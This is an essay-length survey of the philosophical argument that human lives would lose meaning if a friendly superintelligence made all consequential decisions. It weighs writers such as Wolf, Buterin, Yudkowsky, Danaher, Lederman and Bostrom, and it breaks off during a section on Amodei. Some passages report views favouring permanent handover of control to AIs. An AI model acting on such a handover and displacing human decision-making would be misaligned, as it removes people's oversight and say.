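# Loss of human meaning after a technological singularity, and delay through differential technological development

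## What the singularity, consequential decisions and meaning refer to

According to the argument from meaning, people would find it harder to live meaningful lives if machines far more capable than them made every decision that matters, even if the machines were friendly and everyone was comfortable. The accompanying proposal is to delay such a future by slowing some technologies and speeding up others (differential technological development) until there is a way for people to survive and keep what they need for meaningful lives. The debate needs narrower definitions of "singularity" and "meaning", because in everyday use "singularity" can refer to anything from fast gadgets to the end of the world, and "meaning" to anything from contentment to God's plan.

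### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition sometimes left out when others quote him. He expected the machine before the year 2000. He did not favor delay, and his paper opens with the claim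 that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be so fast that people's existing models of the world stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves about four years in his forecast. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing part, which is that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Even in Vinge's best case, the most he hopes for people who choose to stay as they are is kind treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". That is very close to the world that concerns the argument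 from meaning, in which people are comfortable and only appear to be in command.

The philosopher David Chalmers later organised the reasoning into three steps in *The Singularity* (2010): machines match human intelligence, then exceed the cleverest human, and then exceed that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He reserved the word "superintelligence" for machines at the last step. In this debate, it covers any machine, or system of machines, that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, including planning and judgement. Each of Chalmers's steps holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of inclination, and active prevention. Deliberate delay is a defeater in this sense, so a person can accept Good's argument about machines designing machines and still think that people have some choice about the timing.

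Chalmers also explained why the change might become too fast for people to supervise. Suppose that machine designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that they run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years. Chalmers conceded that physical limits would stop the series long before infinity, but people would also lose track long before that point. A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more capable than people drive technical change faster than people can follow or direct.

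The argument from meaning also assumes a friendly superintelligence, one that reliably wants people to do well. This is a large concession, because it sets aside the danger of physical extinction, which Vinge counted among the possible outcomes. The assumption is made to isolate the question of whether there would still be a problem if everything else went well.

### Consequential decisions, and doing as against deciding

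Choosing dinner affects one household for one evening, and a bad choice can be corrected the next. Choosing a career affects how a person spends her days for decades, what she earns, and perhaps where her children grow up, but most of the effects still fall on her and the people close to her. Choosing a country's energy policy affects what millions of people pay for heat and what air they breathe. Because power stations run for decades, it also constrains people who were not yet born at the time of the vote.

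A consequential decision is a choice that settles how things go for many people or for a long time. Energy policy does both. Choosing a career is a borderline case because its effects last a long time but reach few people, and choosing what to have for dinner is not consequential. A friendly superintelligence could let people keep choosing their own dinners and careers, so the dispute is about decisions on the scale of energy policy.

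A woman who becomes a nurse may help thousands of patients, but if she had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired somebody else. Her counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happens with her act and what would have happened without it, and it may be much smaller than the total good she does directly. So a person under machine rule could still choose a career, but the choice could make less difference to what happens.

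Doing a task is also different from deciding what should be done. An electrician who wires a wind farm is doing a task that exists because ministers and voters chose wind over gas. People could have either role without the other. Machines might build and run an entire power grid while a parliament still set its targets. Or everyone might be employed at good wages, laying every cable by hand, but following a plan that no human chose.

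A person can also decide in name only, as when a minister signs whatever plan a machine gives her because she cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. It would be a stretch to credit someone with a decision unless they could have judged the plan and their refusal would have changed the outcome. Vinge's masters of godlike slaves may be in the minister's position.

### What philosophers mean by meaning in life

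Philosophers distinguish the meaning *of* life, which is about whether the human species or the universe has a point, from meaning *in* life, which one person's life can have more or less of. The argument from meaning is about meaning in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) reports no agreed analysis of the concept but a fair amount of common ground. Most philosophers in the field think that meaning is good for its own sake, comes in degrees, and is distinct from both happiness and morally right conduct. Judging that a life has little meaning in it does not imply that the person counts for less.

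Philosophers usually distinguish meaning from happiness with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant experiences. Life inside it could be happy, but very few people would offer it as an example of a meaningful life. Susan Wolf, whose account has been the most influential on this part of the subject, gives an example of meaning without enjoyment. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), she describes spending an hour in a drab hospital room with a brother who is irritable and in pain. She does not enjoy the visit, think it is good for her, or believe that duty compels her to go. She goes out of love, and she considers acts of this kind central to a meaningful life. Meaning also differs from morality, since a scientific discovery or years of excellent dancing can add meaning to a life without making the scientist or the dancer a better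 person.

The argument depends on distinguishing meaning from happiness and goodness. A friendly superintelligence would presumably make people happy, and it might ensure that they treated each other decently. If meaning were the same as happiness or goodness, there would be no reason to worry about losing it.

Subjectivists hold that what gives a person's life meaning depends on that person's own attitudes. In Harry Frankfurt's version, life is meaningful to the extent that one loves or cares about something. The view fits the experience of being absorbed in one's work, and it explains why meaning motivates a particular person. Critics object with cases such as a man who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Some subjectivists accept that his life is meaningful if he cares enough. If they are right, machine rule threatens meaning only for people who care about deciding,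 and only for as long as they care.

Objectivists hold that some activities are worth doing however anyone feels about them. The standard examples are the good (love and morality), the true (inquiry) and the beautiful (creative work). The purest objectivists think a person's feelings matter only as motivation. On their view, Mother Teresa's life would have been no less meaningful if she had found her charity work tedious. Several of them are consequentialists, who measure meaning by the good that a life brings about. Their assessment of a life depends heavily on whether they count all the good a person does or only the good that would not have happened without her.

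Wolf combines the two in a hybrid account, on which "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Her main test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity and put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this turned a wretched existence into a very good one. Wolf disagrees, because the rolling still comes to nothing. She adds that Sisyphus may be worse off in one respect, since the substance must have either deluded him about what stone-rolling is worth or dulled his mind until he could no longer see its futility.

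Wolf then considers the reverse case, in which the rolling stone happens to scare off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community, but Sisyphus neither knows nor cares. His labour now does some good, but Wolf sees no more reason than before to call his life meaningful, because on her view a person must care about the same activity that makes the life worthwhile.

They also have to meet in something the person does. In Wolf's view, one has to create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise actively affirm a valuable thing, not just admire it from a distance. The slogan in Wolf's 2010 book of the same title adds that one must be "able to do something about it or with it". If machines handle the climate entirely, a citizen who cares deeply about it satisfies the first part of the slogan but may not satisfy this added clause.

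An earlier essay by Wolf, summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolf on the Meaning of Life* (2019), reaches a similar view by asking what meaningless lives lack. The Blob, who watches sitcoms and drinks beer in a haze, lacks engagement. The Useless life is busy but has no worthwhile aim, like that of a farmer who buys land to grow corn to feed pigs to buy more land. The Bankrupt life has both engagement and a worthy aim but fails, like that of a scientist who is weeks away from a result when somebody else announces it. In this essay, Wolf therefore holds that a meaningful life requires active and at least somewhat successful engagement in projects of positive value. The scientist's case matters for what follows because her counterfactual contribution shrank to a few weeks even though nothing was wrong with her work.

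Wolf does not require a project to be large. She rejects the literal reading of the advice to join "something larger than oneself", since a person can find meaning in caring for a disabled partner or an ageing parent. The wider literature does not tie meaning directly to power either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objective theories characteristically make meaning depend on exercising agency, normally by making choices. This is the nearest thing to a general link between meaning and deciding, but it is loose, because the choice can be as minor as taking up the cello. A few recent writers deny even the need for agency, arguing that being loved or resting can add meaning to a life.

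Psychologists mostly study how meaningful people *feel* their lives to be. *The three meanings of meaning in life* (Martela and Steger) divides that feeling into coherence (a sense that one's life is comprehensible), purpose (a sense of core goals and direction) and significance (a sense that one's life has inherent value and is worth living). *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning in life* (Martela and Steger, 2023) used a questionnaire that covers all three. *Meaning Is About Mattering* argues for paying more attention to a feeling closely related to significance, the sense that one's existence matters. The loss of decisions probably threatens that sense most, because a person may understand her world and have plenty of goals while suspecting that nothing would go differently without her. Since all these are feelings, Sisyphus after his injection might score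 high on every question, and Wolf's doubt about him would remain.

### Four losses

Worries about advanced machines tend to treat four different losses as one. The most familiar is the loss of paid work, along with the wage, schedule and standing among colleagues it provides. Vinge expected this loss, with productive work left to a smaller and smaller elite. Losing paid work need not bring the other losses. A retired teacher, for example, can still vote, campaign and write a symphony.

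A person can also lose achievements while keeping her job. Wolf's scientist still has her salary and laboratory after the rival announcement, but she has lost the accomplishment. If machines always succeeded first, she might stop seeing a reason to try.

A different loss, usually called disempowerment, occurs when people can no longer steer their societies, either because machines have taken control by force or because people have handed over decisions one at a time. A well-paid engineer who lives in a country where she cannot vote experiences a mild version of it, even though she still has her work and her achievements.

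Last, people may lose their lives, which takes everything else along. The assumption of a friendly superintelligence excludes this case.

The argument from meaning is chiefly about people losing their say in consequential decisions. It also covers achievements that depend on having that say. A campaigner who spends ten years getting lead out of petrol has achieved something only because people could decide what went into petrol. If humans no longer made that decision, she would have nobody to persuade. Running a marathon or playing a Bach suite well does not depend on collective decisions in this way, so such achievements could survive that loss. Paid work bears on the argument mainly as a source of evidence. Researchers have been able to follow people who lost their jobs, but they cannot yet study a comfortable population that has lost its say in every important decision, because none exists.

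## The case that rule by machines would make meaning harder to find

Most writers who defend the argument from meaning defend only part of it, and several of them were arguing about novels. Numbered premises make it easier to see who supports what:

1. Machines come to decide better than people on everything consequential.
2. The decisions therefore pass to the machines.
3. People's projects then become optional, or people carry them out on the machines' behalf.
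4. Meaning in life depends in part on having projects that matter.
5. So meaning becomes harder to find.

Premise 3 covers two situations. A woman who climbs a mountain just because she wants to has an optional project, since nobody loses anything if she stays at home. A diplomat who negotiates a peace on terms that a machine chose does consequential work, but the project is the machine's. Premise 4 includes the words "in part" because hardly anyone thinks that friendship or music counts for nothing. People can dispute what makes a project matter, but most of the writers here mean that somebody needs the result.

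Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone. Voters still choose governments even though a panel of experts might choose better, and they could keep control of energy policy on the same grounds. Something else has to push people to hand decisions to machines, such as competition, convenience or a belief that they should.

### Who expects machines to decide

Some of the clearest support for the first two premises comes from people who would welcome the result. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published an essay in 2026 in favour of handing off to AIs. Its main argument is that AIs would make much better decisions than people on a range of consequential subjects. The essay favours AIs that revise their values in response to careful philosophy, and its author worries about amoral AIs that maximise profit and end up with most of the world's resources.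 The essay forecasts premise 1 and recommends premise 2 on that basis.

Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a more resigned attitude. An employee of a big AI laboratory told her that once superintelligence exists, he sees no option for humanity except permanent rule by an AI, which he hopes will be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, in which everybody dies. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco count this "handover", as they call it, among the better outcomes.

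Teslo attributes a warmer version to the blogger Scott Alexander. As she understands him, if people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned (that it reliably wanted what is good for them), he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's too. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it was aligned, at what point most of humanity would get to consent, and what democracy would mean afterwards. Her concern closest to premise 3 is how people would remain useful to one another. The people she meets treat the permanent displacement of human labour as almost a given, but she has heard hardly any satisfying answer to this question.

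Teslo's evidence is a few weeks of conversations and some essays, and she warns that working close to a technology does not make people much better at predicting its effects on society. The employee's resignation suggests that some of the people building the machines believe premise 2, as opponents of AI do, but it is not evidence that the premise is true.

### The Culture, and people as pets

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, says he asked people for a depiction, from science fiction or anywhere else, of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. The most common answer by far was the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks.

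The Culture is about eleven thousand years old. It has no money, because it can produce more than its citizens could reasonably ask for, and plenty of living space, mostly on artificial worlds called Orbitals. The human citizens are healthy and as good-looking as they choose to be, and they have glands that release pleasant drugs on command. They could live indefinitely, but most choose to die after about four hundred years, apparently out of boredom. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the large ships and the population centres. The Minds mean well, although they can be sneaky. Banks knew that not everyone would find this society attractive. The first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, follows an outsider who is fighting the Culture and is convinced that it will take the meaning out of life.

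Buterin agrees that life there looks good on the surface, but he objects that the Minds are completely in charge and that people in the stories are only pawns who perform tasks for them. He finds even the supposedly meaningful roles implausible, because the Minds could do everything themselves. When he asked ChatGPT why the Minds give people roles at all, he found the answers underwhelming. He concludes that it seems very hard to have a world dominated by friendly superintelligence in which humans are "anything other than pets".

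A well-kept dog is safe, fed and loved, but a person in its position would still depend on the owner's goodwill and have no say in where the household lives or what it does. If we assume that a superintelligence would be friendly, we need not worry about its goodwill, but people would still have no say. This lack of control seems to be what troubles Buterin, since he wants a future in which people "retain meaningful agency over the world". He adds that a stable balance among many superintelligences would still leave people as pets, so he is objecting to more than monopoly.

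Buterin's essay mainly supports premises 1 to 3 and offers no theory of meaning in life. He expects a superintelligence to be far more intelligent and better informed than any human who gave it orders, and he thinks competition would favour civilisations whose people leave control to machines. His version of differential technological development, d/acc, is partly a response to this prospect.

He also quotes at length from "Against the Culture", an essay by Gavin Leech. One of Leech's complaints is that people are not the protagonists of the Culture novels. A human character who seems to be doing something large and serious is nearly always the agent of an AI. Leech mentions Zakalwe as one of the few exceptions, since he can do immoral things the Minds do not want to do. This complaint is the second half of premise 3, in which people carry out projects for the machines.

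Leech's other complaint is that the projects people choose for themselves risk being inauthentic, because a machine could do almost all of them better. A citizen who wants real stakes in these optional projects has to remove her own safety net. She can order the Mind not to catch her if she falls off a cliff she is climbing for the sake of it, or delete the backups of her mind so that she could actually die. Otherwise, she can leave for an old-fashioned, less free civilisation, or join Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other societies, and spread freedom there.

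*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) reads the politics more harshly. It argues that the Minds cannot inspect one another for bad intentions, so the established Minds keep power through physical strength and monitoring. The values of the founding Minds must therefore be locked in. If that is right, a human citizen who came to think the founders had made a mistake could still choose her own career and face, but she could probably do nothing to correct the mistake.

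Novels may be weak evidence, since Banks could have written the Minds differently. They still give Buterin's argument some support, because a novelist needs human characters with something to do. Banks therefore had a strong incentive to find them important work, but he mostly came up with errands for the Minds.

Buterin's informal survey points the other way, though. He asked people for a future they would *want* to live in, and they chose the Culture. They may not have noticed who was in charge, or they may have noticed and not minded. The Culture may also have been the best of a poor selection, since Buterin found most fictional futures with AI unappealing. He gives no numbers, and his question could not distinguish between these explanations. The answers do at least show that many people, when they imagine a comfortable future, either overlook the loss of control or don't find it decisive.

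### Losing the leading role

Leech quotes a line from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), that "the humans need to be needed" although the Minds do not need them. Yudkowsky, who was among the first to work on how to make a superintelligence friendly, used the Culture in that essay to ask what people would lose. So the critiques by Yudkowsky, Leech and Buterin are better seen as one line of thought than as three independent conclusions.

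Yudkowsky begins with some smaller faults in the Culture. Its people play very complicated games, but the results have no lasting consequences for their lives. When they want something, they ask a Mind how to get it, and the Mind provides it instead of telling them to work it out themselves. They do not seem to get any smarter over four hundred years, and Yudkowsky suspects this has something to do with why they choose to die.

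Yudkowsky thinks the main problem is the same as the one in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children arrive in Narnia and fight the White Witch, but Aslan, the great talking lion, defeats her. Aslan had also mustered the armies before the children arrived. There is no obvious reason he needs them, and Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense if the children led the armies themselves. As he puts it, "this story has an extra lion". The Minds would have the same effect on the Culture even if they never meddled with anyone.

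Yudkowsky asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer a world with the same technology, lifespan, wealth, freedom and opportunity, but without any Minds to take over the role of main character. An imagined critic replies that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest. He answers that the critic has then admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil.

This is a good reply, but it only shows that being overshadowed is a drawback. The benefits could still far outweigh it, and a parent whose child had an incurable disease might accept it without hesitation. The test also gives no further argument to a reader who would rather have the Minds around. Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise. He says people have only their own preferences from which to construct the future, and he calls this preference highly informative but not conclusive.

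Yudkowsky's most direct support for premise 4 is a passage about charity. Banks writes that the Culture's good works were the only justification for the easy life its people enjoyed. Yudkowsky finds this unstable, because rescuing people cannot give life a lasting meaning if there will eventually be nobody left to rescue. Even before then, the Minds could do the rescuing better and faster, so good works can hardly justify the human lives. He also dismisses the idea of giving people meaning through little roles that any Mind could fill better "in a flash". Wolf objects to Sisyphus's injection on the similar grounds that arranging for someone to feel useful is not enough.

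Yudkowsky objects to having minds far greater than his own on the same "playing field" as people, but not to their existence. He believes the universe already contains vast numbers of them. He would also like people to grow into Minds themselves, at a rate that is good for them. He suggests giving minds that do not exist yet a different emotional make-up, so that they would not feel overshadowed. This implies that the need to be needed is a feature of human psychology that other minds might lack.

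He defends a preference for people being the main characters of their own history, which is close to a claim about meaning but not the same. When his imagined critic accuses him of repeating the claim that souls will shrivel from "loss of meaning", he replies that this is not what he is saying. He supports premise 3 and much of premise 4, but it would be wrong to cite him as saying that life under the Minds would be meaningless.

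### Becoming recipients of benefits

The Irish philosopher John Danaher thinks that something similar could happen without any superintelligence. His paper *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019) relies on a distinction between moral agents and moral patients. An agent can form goals, act on them and take responsibility for its actions. A patient can be harmed or benefited, and others have duties towards it, but it does not take charge of its own moral life. Babies are patients, and most adults are both.

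Philosophers usually treat agency as a status that people either have or lack. Danaher accepts that robots will not take this status away, but he thinks people can exercise their agency more or less, and compares it to a muscle that wastes away without use. His example of someone exercising it fully is a philosophy student who reads Peter Singer's case for effective altruism, examines the arguments closely, becomes convinced, and devotes herself to doing as much good as she can with her giving. Someone who passively receives what others provide exercises it least.

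He argues that anything that suppresses moral agency threatens some of the foundational values of modern civilisation, and that current trends in robotics and AI are likely to suppress it. He gives three reasons for thinking that agency is foundational. In the ethical tradition dating back to the ancient Greeks, a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty through action. Liberal states justify rights and limits on coercion by appealing to their citizens' capacity to choose. And much moral progress has consisted in recognising agency in people to whom others had denied it, particularly slaves and women.

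Danaher uses driving to explain how the suppression works. A car originally enhanced its driver's agency, because she chose where to go and the car took her further than she could walk. Collision alarms then took over some of the sensing, and cruise control took over some of the acting. A car with no steering wheel takes over all of both. This loss of agency is not serious by itself, since the passenger may spend the journey on something more important. It becomes a problem only if machines move into all the main areas in which people exercise agency, and Danaher discusses three of them.

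Work lets people meet one another's needs and develop virtues, and many find meaning in it. If machines took the jobs, a basic income could replace the wages, but people would no longer earn their income by producing something of value. Danaher grants that a lot of work is miserable and that losing it might free people for better things. However, this depends on machines not having taken over those better things too.

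The obvious candidate is politics, where Danaher expects people to keep their formal authority but use it less and less. Suppose an algorithm recommends denying someone welfare because of suspected fraud. An official who follows the recommendation exercises some agency, but if she does not understand the reasons and is not inclined to question them, Danaher says she is little more than a "rubber stamp". Premise 2 would then come true without anyone announcing a transfer of power.

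That leaves private life, where people could still pursue fitness, friendship and art. Danaher sees "some sliver of hope" here, but notes that people already let algorithms match them with partners and use devices to push themselves to exercise. This is the least convincing of his three cases. Someone whose watch prompts her to go for a run still has to run, and she can take the watch off, whereas a citizen can't opt out of a welfare system.

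In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Berman Chan replies that Danaher has not defended two assumptions. The first is that AI will otherwise be friendly and will not destroy people. This is a deliberate premise of the argument from meaning, so the criticism does not affect it. The second is that people will largely give in to the temptation to rely too much on AI for motivation and decisions. This criticism is harder to avoid, since people who can hand over their decisions can also refuse to. Danaher does offer some reasons for pessimism: the profit motive, governments' need to cope with a complex world, and psychological biases. He also hopes that his warning will help prevent what it predicts, and he ends by urging people to exercise their agency now.

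Danaher's paper is about moral agency, so applying it to meaning takes a further step. Objective theories provide one by linking meaning to agency. But small choices count too, so meaning would be at risk only if machines suppressed agency in nearly every part of life. The paper supports premises 2 and 3 well for work and government but less well for private life, where most people would look for meaning if they could no longer find it in the other two.

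### Discovery, service and taking part

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, has had fits of dread about once a week since the release of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he asks whether the dread is justified. The essay contains some of the best statements of the pessimistic case, although Lederman rejects the strong form of that case.

Lederman grew up thinking that one way to live well was to discover something. His heroes were the last of the great polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogsleds. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, saw Amundsen's flag, and was devastated to have come all that way "without the reward of priority". Scott died on the return journey. By 1926, Amundsen was flying over the North Pole in an airship. Lederman thinks that the exploration of ideas may now be nearing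 its end, as polar exploration was then. Discoveries are scarce, because nobody can be the first to see a place that somebody else has already seen. If machines make all the remaining discoveries, nobody will be able to devote their life to making them.

Lederman would like this to be a good argument for dread, but he no longer thinks it is. Suppose we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse, because he is the one who relieved an enormous amount of human suffering. So the discovery matters because of what it brings about, and being first does not matter in itself.

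The example counts against the value of priority but does little against premise 4. The alien kept penicillin to itself, so Fleming's patients still needed him. A friendly superintelligence would presumably share the drug as soon as it found it. Fleming would then have lost both his priority and the good he did, and the argument from meaning is about the second loss.

Lederman discusses this loss as a loss of service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He considers service good in itself, unlike discovery. If machines met all important needs, people would have no diseases left to cure and no suffering to relieve. He says everyone should agree that this would be a loss of some value. "Hardline pessimists" go further and hold that it would be a loss on balance, which nothing else could make up for.

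Lederman is drawn to that view but rejects it. He argues that most work is bad and that pessimists tend to forget this. He cites Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan whose 2021 post praising "lying flat" resonated with overworked young people across China. He also thinks it is somewhat narcissistic to lament the end of disease and need because it deprives one of the chance to be a hero.

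Lederman compares the grief that remains to how people feel about the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation, from a time when people there depended on chestnuts for food. Mourning the dialects is reasonable, but even the old people do not want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. In a reply to a reader, Lederman says one aim of the essay was to show that hostility to such a future comes from personal grief and not from a well-founded belief that the future would be worse.

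Lederman also describes how people could lose their place in a shared project even if their own contributions were never essential, which adds to premise 3. He says that he is no star and works in a backwater of human thought, but he understands enough of what the stars are doing to feel part of a joint effort to advance knowledge and improve the world. He shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. In that case, Lederman could not follow the great projects well enough to feel part of them.

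### How much harder, and for whom

The strongest version of the conclusion is that meaning would become impossible. Lederman finds something close to this in the young Karl Marx's 1844 notebooks, which describe people realising their nature by producing things that meet one another's needs. On this view, people could never fully realise their nature if nobody needed anything from anyone else. The strongest version is easy to attack, because one convincing example of a meaningful life without work that others need would refute it.

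Most of the arguments here depend on much weaker claims. Danaher says technology will suppress people's agency but not take it away, and Teslo warns that even the good futures may preserve far less of what people love about being human than they imagine. Buterin's argument requires only that pets lack something worth having. A few people flourishing under machine rule would not refute any of these claims.

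Even the weaker conclusion goes slightly beyond the premises. Premises 3 and 4 show that people would lose one source of meaning, but meaning would be harder to find only if other sources did not grow enough to make up for the loss. Lederman accepts the loss and expects the other sources to grow, so he can share much of the pessimists' reasoning and still think that the future could be much better overall.

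He expects children who grow up in such a world to know how to live in it, but he is less confident about his own generation. He doubts that he could adapt, because his parents taught him to be proud of contributing to society. On this view, the difficulty would mainly affect people who had already built their lives around being useful, and it might fade as they died.

Leech suspects that few people need to be needed, or need it enough to give up the comforts, because most people "do not live on this scale". If he is right, machine rule would deprive most people of very little meaning, since they were never going to end a war or cure a disease. But Lederman says he does not live on that scale either, and he still expects to lose the sense of taking part in something he can understand. People who follow the news, vote and argue about where their country is going may have more of that sense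 than Leech allows.

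## The case that people could live meaningfully without the important decisions

Writers who think people could live well without the important decisions try to name the other sources of meaning that Lederman expects to grow. They usually grant, at least for the sake of argument, that machines would decide better. They dispute premise 4 because they think a project can matter even if nobody needs the result, and that much of what makes a life meaningful is not a project.

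### Games in utopia

One detailed answer comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits's theory of games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, and the quickest way would be to carry it there. The rules forbid this, and the golfer accepts them because without them there would be no golf. Suits thought every game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and a player who accepts the inefficiency for the sake of the activity.

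Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply every material good on request, nobody has psychological troubles, and people already know everything. Since nobody there needs to do anything, he concluded that they would play games. Two of his characters resist this, Striver because he wants to build houses and Seeker because he wants to make discoveries. Suits lets them do so but points out that carpentry and science have become games. A machine could produce the house at once, so Striver accepts an unnecessary obstacle when he saws the planks himself. Seeker is like someone doing a crossword who refuses to look at the printed solution.

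Suits also imagined how his utopia might end. The Strivers and Seekers decide that a life of mere games is scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again. Then they convince everyone else that the computers are humanity's enemies, and they ban them. Suits thought these people were deluding themselves, but even while defending play, he evidently thought it likely that some people would feel the way the argument from meaning says they would.

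Thomas Hurka explained why the games Suits described might be worth playing. In *Games and the Good* (2006), he argued that achieving something difficult is good in itself, whatever the goal. He compared this to knowledge, where a scientific law that explains a hundred facts is worth more than a hundred unconnected facts because it organises them. Similarly, a chess player who gives up a bishop to reach the enemy king ten moves later has organised many small steps under one aim. Noughts and crosses has very little of this value because it offers almost nothing to organise.

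If Hurka is right, chess satisfies the objective half of Wolf's account, and a person who loves chess satisfies the subjective half. Sisyphus would still fail the objective half, since rolling a stone takes effort but hardly any planning. However, Hurka thinks that success in a game deserves less admiration than success in an equally difficult activity that produces a great good or prevents a great evil, such as political reform or medical research. A utopia has no great evils left to prevent, so on his view the best kind of achievement would disappear and a lesser kind would remain.

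Danaher recommended a future of this sort in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), published the same year as his warning about moral patiency. He thinks paid work is bad for most people and that they should welcome losing it, but he still worries that machines will leave them passive. He compares two remedies. In the "cyborg utopia", people upgrade their brains and bodies to keep up with the machines and go on running the world. In the "virtual utopia", they stop competing and put their effort into pursuits whose stakes are mostly internal, such as chess. A game played on a physical board counts as virtual in this sense, so no headset is needed.

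Danaher prefers the virtual utopia to upgrading people, because the technology for upgrades may not arrive in time, and upgraded workers might just go on competing for jobs. He also thinks enhancement could disrupt human values in unforeseeable ways. Players in the virtual utopia would still choose, plan and improve, so they would exercise the agency he fears people will otherwise gradually lose. However, they would leave the consequential decisions to someone or something else. A chess club could set its own rules, for example, but its members would have no say in whether the building stays open.

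### What Bostrom removes and what he keeps

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether leisure itself would survive in a "solved world", where technology has come close to its physical limits and people govern themselves well. He assumes that all this has gone right so that he can ask what would be left to live for, much as the argument from meaning assumes that the superintelligence is friendly.

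Bostrom describes people losing their reasons for acting in stages. Paid work goes first, because machines do it better or more cheaply. He calls this shallow redundancy. The usual reply is that people would have more leisure, but most leisure activities also have a practical purpose, as when people go to the gym partly to get fit or read partly to learn. In a solved world, a drug could provide the fitness and a machine could put the knowledge directly into the brain. Even parents might find that a robot was better at settling the baby. Anyone who kept running on a treadmill would have to do it for its own sake. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. It goes well beyond losing a say over energy policy, because it also affects private life, where Danaher saw some hope. People could also redesign their own minds, so they would not even need activities to prevent boredom.

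He then offers five lines of defence. One is pleasure, which he thinks intellectuals dismiss too quickly, since people in a solved world could feel far better than anyone does now. Another is the content of experience, because people could enjoy beauty and understanding instead of featureless bliss. A third is activity, because people could do things they value for their own sake. The other two, artificial purpose and what he calls sociocultural entanglement, are the most relevant to premise 4.

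To create an artificial purpose, a person adopts a goal that she can reach only by her own effort. For example, she might aim to climb a mountain unaided, which rules out having a machine carry her to the top. But because she made up the goal, she can drop it as soon as her legs hurt. She could use neurotechnology to make herself care about it, but that is uncomfortably similar to Sisyphus's injection. A goal that comes from somebody else works better. Suppose her father wants her to learn a piano piece and play it at his birthday party. A flawless recording would not give him what he wants. Because she cares about him, she has a reason to practise that she did not invent and cannot simply cancel.

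Sociocultural entanglement covers a much wider range of such reasons. People make promises, honour their dead, and belong to families and religions with traditions to keep up. Many of these obligations require a particular person to act. If a man promised his wife that he would tend her grave, sending a robot to do it might not count as keeping the promise.

These examples answer premise 4 well because the father needs something, only his daughter can supply it, and her counterfactual contribution is as large as it could be. But a birthday performance is no replacement for getting lead out of petrol. The answer also depends on people still wanting things from specific individuals. If people could redesign their own desires, the father could decide to be satisfied with the recording.

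Bostrom made a simpler case in a podcast interview, quoted in The AI Philosopher's *Nick Bostrom’s AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me*. He said that young children do not work for a living and seem to have good lives, and that retired people with enough money and perfect health often have great ones. The AI Philosopher objects that children can play only because adults work, and that everyone expects the children to do their part later. He calls it freeloading to receive without ever giving. That charge is less convincing in a solved world, where nobody would be doing chores for anyone else. But the objection does weaken Bostrom's examples, because a child expects to be needed one day and a retired nurse remembers being needed, and neither is true of someone born into a solved world.

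### Tasks that a machine does better

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that it is very likely a mistake to think a task is meaningless just because an AI could do it better. He observed that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to bother them much. He thinks that meaning comes mostly from human relationships, and that people who want a sense of accomplishment could still spend years on a very difficult task.

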